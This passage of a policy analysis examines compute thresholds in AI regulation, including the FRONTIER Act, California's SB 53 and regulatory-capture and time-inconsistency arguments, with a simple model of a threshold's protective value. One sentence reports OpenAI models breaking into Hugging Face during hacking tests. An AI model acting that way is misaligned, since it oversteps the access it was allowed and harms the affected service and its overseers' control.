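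Defining the trigger by the size of the harm alone also ignores probability. A 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion is as bad, on average, as the certainty of losing $1 billion. "Imminent" describes when a harm might happen but not how likely it is, so a cautious judge could read it as requiring a high probability and refuse to act on the 1 per cent chance.

For someone who thinks the possible loss is human extinction, L is so large that almost any probability justifies a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's cap rests on this reasoning, which does not require proof that any particular model is dangerous. Its weakness is that people can imagine a route to extinction for nearly any powerful technology, so the result depends entirely on which tiny probabilities one takes seriously. People who put the risk at 10 per cent will not agree on a cap with people who put it at one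 in a million, even if both groups do the arithmetic carefully.

Officials can reduce the problem by requiring more certainty for longer halts, so that a developer loses weeks instead of years if the first evidence was wrong. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day order needs only a preliminary determination, while a longer order needs a written finding that can withstand a court challenge. AEGIS would do much the same if it let a judge issue a short restraining order before a full hearing.

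The compute threshold in the FRONTIER Act is harder to defend. The Secretary may halt only a "frontier model", defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (printed in the bill as introduced as "10✖26", which literally means 260). Officials may raise that threshold but not lower it, even though they must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower it.

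For a reporting duty, a compute threshold spares small developers from paperwork that would rarely reveal anything. An emergency order requires a finding that a specific model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so harmless small models don't need a compute threshold to protect them. Its only effect is to prevent the Secretary from acting against a dangerous model that falls below it, such as one that took 9 × 10^25 operations. The bill makes a partial exception for models trained largely on the outputs of one already under an order, but the order binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly working with them, so a competitor that had independently distilled the same ability into a smaller model could keep running it.

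## Do thresholds above current systems protect the public or write existing practice into law?

People who call these thresholds empty and people who call them prudent are each making several claims at once, and some of those claims could be true while others are false. Critics say that:

- a high threshold legitimises everything below it
- it demands only what leading companies already do
- governments or companies move it when models get close.

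Defenders say that:

- it commits a government before companies have much to lose
- it gives officials time to build reporting channels and expertise
- it changes companies' plans before any model reaches it.

All six could be true of the same law. A legislature might require only what companies already do and raise the threshold two years later, but still train a team of officials in the meantime.

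### Do high thresholds neglect present harms?

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a company that makes language models for businesses, accepts that a threshold above existing models is sensible for future risks, but objects that models far below it already invent facts, spread misinformation and repeat the biases in their training data. These harms depend on what a model learned from and where people use it. If one model searches a historical archive and another, trained with the same compute, summarises hospital patients' notes, a mistake by the second is far more likely to injure someone. Cohere compares judging a model's risk by its training compute to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, regardless of whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a dangling live wire.

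Cohere slightly overstated its case by writing in its summary that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds, since GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra were already above the European one. The paper also isn't independent support for Hooker, because it relies heavily on her essay and she ran Cohere's research laboratory.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias and sexual images made without consent. It defends them as a way to catch "anticipated" risks from abilities that models lack today but may soon have. The dispute is therefore about whether a high threshold makes anyone less likely to deal with present harms.

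Cohere thinks thresholds could draw attention away from present harms, because safety teams would spend their time on hypothetical dangers. It doesn't measure this effect, which looks small for a simple reporting duty. The Commerce Department's estimate of the work required by its proposed reporting rule amounts to two or three full-time jobs across the whole industry. Legislators have not obviously lost interest in present harms either. The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025) reports that the legislature also passed bills on chatbots and on AI in the workplace in the same year as SB 53. The EU AI Act regulates risky uses of AI at any level of compute. These examples are weak evidence, since nobody knows what either legislature would have passed without a threshold.

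A weak rule can do more harm if it blocks a stronger one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes how weaker federal regulation overrode state efforts against tobacco. The FRONTIER Act could repeat this by overriding state rules on AI disclosure and incident reporting. The report also lists as an advantage of disclosure rules that companies could reduce their legal liability by demonstrating good practice. A critic would call that legitimisation. A company sued over a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could argue that legislators had considered such models and chosen not to regulate them.

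### What companies already do

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 and wrote that the bill's requirements "would formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. In a press release on the bill, the California State Senate also pointed to voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter essay from spring 2024, had already described a dilemma for governments. If they keep raising the threshold to match the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which already test their own models by attacking them, so the rule adds little. If they leave it alone, cheaper computation eventually brings much of the industry under it. The essay's confidence in the largest companies has proved misplaced. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, so a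 company that runs tests does not necessarily run them safely.

Anthropic answers this criticism by arguing that laboratories can abandon voluntary practices. It warned that without SB 53, they could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes to compete, and said the law would make disclosure "mandatory, not optional".

Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law did not prevent this, because it requires large developers to publish a framework but allows them to weaken the promises in it.

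Companies were also probably not already doing everything the law requires. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and no settled norms for transparency. That finding is compatible with Anthropic's remark if companies know much more than they publish. Bommasani and colleagues write that companies already produce much of the relevant information for internal use, so they can disclose it at little cost. A duty to publish would change the practice of a company that already tests its models but keeps the results private.

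One worry is that disclosure leads to "transparency washing", in which companies publish more but nothing else improves. A proposed remedy is a concrete plan for how officials will use the information. California's yearly review of its threshold is a weak version of such a plan.

### Whose interests does a high threshold serve?

The economist George Stigler gave the classic reason to suspect a rule that an industry welcomes. He argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that people now identify his article with "regulatory capture", though he never used that phrase in it. In Stigler's account, companies seek regulation much as they buy other products, partly to keep out new competitors.

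A high compute threshold is an odd barrier to entry, because it burdens established companies and exempts most newcomers. This is Transformer's main argument. If governments abandoned thresholds and measured danger directly, they would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. Other filters, such as the number of users, often can't be applied until after release, when it may be too late.

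Rules can still favour large companies even if nobody designed them to. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory. American drug rules require proof that a medicine is safe and effective, but large companies can bear the cost more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but compliance costs drove many small banks out of the market. David Sacks makes a similar argument against a 10^25 threshold. The argument applies much less to a 10^26 threshold, and hardly at all to SB 53's duties for large developers.

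Stigler's theory fits the content of the duties better than the height of the threshold. Technology companies lobbied against SB 53 while legislators were removing audits and cutting fines, and an industry coalition started the 2002 revision of the computer export threshold. But the AI companies have not acted as a single industry, and they split over SB 1047. A ProMarket essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. A company may support a rule because it expects to profit, because it believes the rule is right, or both, and its endorsement alone doesn't show which.

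### Why decide before anyone has a model to lose?

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the best theoretical argument for deciding early. It shows that a well-meaning government can make the best decision at every moment and still get a bad result, because people anticipate its decisions.

Their example is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If the government could commit to building no dams there, nobody would want to live there. But people know the government will protect houses once they are built, so they build them, and the government then builds the dams. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out afterwards.

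The same can happen with an AI model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop, would bring its developer $3 billion, and would cause expected harm of $2.5 billion to other people. Before development, the balance for society is

3 − 1 − 2.5 = −$0.5 billion,

so nobody should build it. Once the developer has spent the money, the balance from releasing the model is

3 − 2.5 = +$0.5 billion,

and a government that considers only the future should allow it. A developer who expects this goes ahead and makes $2 billion. If the government had bound itself to refuse, the developer would never have started.

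Kydland and Prescott express the mistake as a missing term. Let x be the developer's decision today, g the government's decision later, and S the welfare of society. When the government chooses g, it treats x as settled and so ignores

(∂x/∂g) × (dS/dx),

which is how much the developer's decision responds to the expected policy, multiplied by how much that decision affects society. If either factor is zero, deciding case by case does no harm.

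This reasoning supports caps and promises to halt much more than it supports reporting triggers. A government that has promised only to ask for a report has not committed to refusing anything, so the developer in the example would file the report and collect its $2 billion. The commitment must also be hard to undo. Any president could revoke Executive Order 14110 by signing another order, and a new president did so within a day of taking office.

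Commitment can protect developers too. Kydland and Prescott's other example is patents. The public would gain if anyone could copy an existing invention, but if a government always allowed this, people would soon invent less. A stable compute threshold reassures startups in the same way.

Another argument for acting early is that it may make a rule easier to agree on. The economist James Buchanan, with co-authors including Geoffrey Brennan, observed that people who would fight over a particular decision may accept a general rule if they can't tell how it will affect them. If the rule applies to everyone and will last for years, each person has reason to choose terms they could live with in any position. Delaying the rule's start should add to the uncertainty. *Lagged implementation as an element in constitutional strategy* (Buchanan 1994) treats delay as a tool for making such rules.

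The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that rule-makers are often so uncertain. In Bet On It's *Magna Carta Club*, he argues that most constitutional rules are about "permanently locking in existing political advantages". AI thresholds give his view some support, because in 2023 the few companies that could afford a run of 10^26 operations could guess that the threshold would soon apply to them. There was still some uncertainty, since the first company known to have crossed 10^26, xAI, was only a few months old when Biden signed the order.

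The Californian bills are a rough test of Buchanan's argument, and they count against it. No model had crossed SB 1047's threshold when the bill reached Governor Newsom, yet major developers opposed it and he vetoed it. SB 53 became law even though Grok-3 had already exceeded its threshold of 10^26 operations. How heavy the duties were seems to have mattered more than whether anyone had crossed the threshold.

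Bommasani and colleagues use the history of internet security to argue for acting early. Researchers had warned about weak computer security since at least the 1970s, but the internet's designers built it for a small community of trusted users. In 1988 a student's self-copying program infected between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. Many of the weaknesses remained afterwards because so much already depended on the original design. This is a good argument for early safety rules but a weaker one for high thresholds, because a rule that places no requirements on current systems does not make their design any safer.

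### A rough model of a threshold's value

The claims can be combined in a simple formula for the protective value of a threshold over, say, ten years:

V = p × s × d × H − R

- p is the chance that a dangerous model would cross the threshold at its present level.
- s is the chance that nobody moves or repeals the threshold first.
- d is the chance that someone detects the crossing and acts on it.
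- H is the harm that action would avert.
- R is the harm from false reassurance, such as officials neglecting models below the threshold.

Suppose p is 0.8 and both s and d are 0.5. The threshold then works with a probability of

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

If H is $10 billion, the expected benefit is $2 billion before subtracting R, the cost of false reassurance. If R is $500 million, the threshold has a net benefit of $1.5 billion. If R is more than $2 billion, the public would be better off without the threshold.

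The table shows the effect of making each factor certain while leaving the others alone.

| Improvement | Calculation | Chance that the threshold works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| A dangerous model is certain to cross | 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nobody moves the threshold first | 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Someone always detects the crossing and acts | 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.40 |

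Improving the weakest factor helps most, and which factor is weakest differs from rule to rule. For Executive Order 14110 it was probably survival. For SB 53 it is probably detection and action, because the law requires few incident reports and gives nobody the power to halt a model. Its survival is more secure, since only the legislature can change the number. With guesses of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, which are meant for comparing the factors rather than as exact estimates, SB 53 would work about 6 per cent of the time. Raising both of the stronger factors to 1 would increase this only to 10 per cent, while raising detection and action to 0.5 would increase it to 32 per cent.

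The chance that a dangerous model crosses the threshold may also be falling as post-training improves. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, but that compute for such training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. If half of the dangerous models that would have crossed the threshold now stay below it, p drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and the chance that the threshold works drops to 0.1. False reassurance also does more harm, because more of the danger comes from models below the threshold, which nobody is checking.

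The factors may also not be independent, in which case multiplying their averages can give the wrong result. Suppose a government would keep its threshold with a probability of 0.9 if no dangerous model came near it, but only 0.4 if one did. The average is still 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. But the threshold is useful only when a model approaches, so the correct figure for s is 0.4 and the result is 0.16 instead of 0.2. If pressure to move a threshold peaks just before someone crosses it, its survival through years when no model came near is poor evidence that it will survive when one does.

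The formula omits any benefit that a threshold produces before a system crosses it. It would therefore assign WTO tariff ceilings almost no value in countries whose tariffs never reach them, and the research on exporters suggests that this would be wrong. A fuller version would add a term for the safeguards that companies build and the skills that officials acquire before any system reaches the threshold.

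### What would confirm or refute each claim?

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it | Cases to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| It legitimises everything below | A court or agency excuses a harmful model because it is below the threshold, or a weaker rule overrides a stricter one | Officials keep acting against harmful models below it | EU AI Act, SB 53, FRONTIER Act |
| It demands only what leading companies already do | Covered companies test and disclose the same things before and after the law | A company publishes its first framework because of the law, or tries to drop a practice and can't | SB 53, EU Code of Practice |
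| It moves when approached | Authorities raise or repeal it around the time of a crossing, without new evidence about the danger | It survives several crossings, or moves only by a rule fixed in advance | Computer exports, the 14-day rule, Anthropic's pledge to pause |
| It commits a government early | Officials enforce it against an expensive finished model | They repeal it or grant exceptions once a company has spent the money | Executive Order 14110, SALT II, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty |
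| It builds channels and expertise | Officials handle the first crossing better than those in places without such a rule | Reports go unread, or trained staff leave before they are needed | The Commerce Department's survey, the European Commission's enforcement |
| It changes plans before it binds | Company records show a smaller run, a delay or new safeguards because of the threshold | Companies make the same plans with and without it | WTO tariff ceilings, Claude Opus 4, Europe's first emissions cap |

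Changing a threshold does not prove that it was worthless. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as it sets them out beforehand. Transformer proposed a similar rule in 2024, under which governments would set a threshold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, test every model above it, and raise it if they found nothing dangerous. Under that rule, the threshold should have stayed where it was, because OpenAI could not rule out dangerous biological abilities in ChatGPT agent, released a few weeks before GPT-5. A government that raised the threshold anyway would give critics much better evidence that it was worthless than one that raised it after years of reassuring tests.

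Officials will struggle to build expertise under a threshold that nobody has crossed, because they receive few reports to practise on. In American aviation, NASA runs a system that collects confidential reports of safety incidents, so its staff can learn without waiting for a disaster. An AI agency could do the same by encouraging reports about smaller models, as California already does. If it receives only a handful of reports each year, its officials will probably be little better prepared for a serious case than newcomers.

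A threshold's effect on companies' plans could show up in how much compute they use to train their models. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 53 models fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 11 would fall in the top fifth of that range, from 6.3 × 10^25 to 10^26. If a regulator with verified compute totals found 25 models there and almost none just above 10^26, the more likely explanation would be that developers were avoiding the legal limit, since efficiency gains alone would be unlikely to stop so many models just short of it. That would be evidence that the threshold had changed their plans, though not in the way its defenders hoped.
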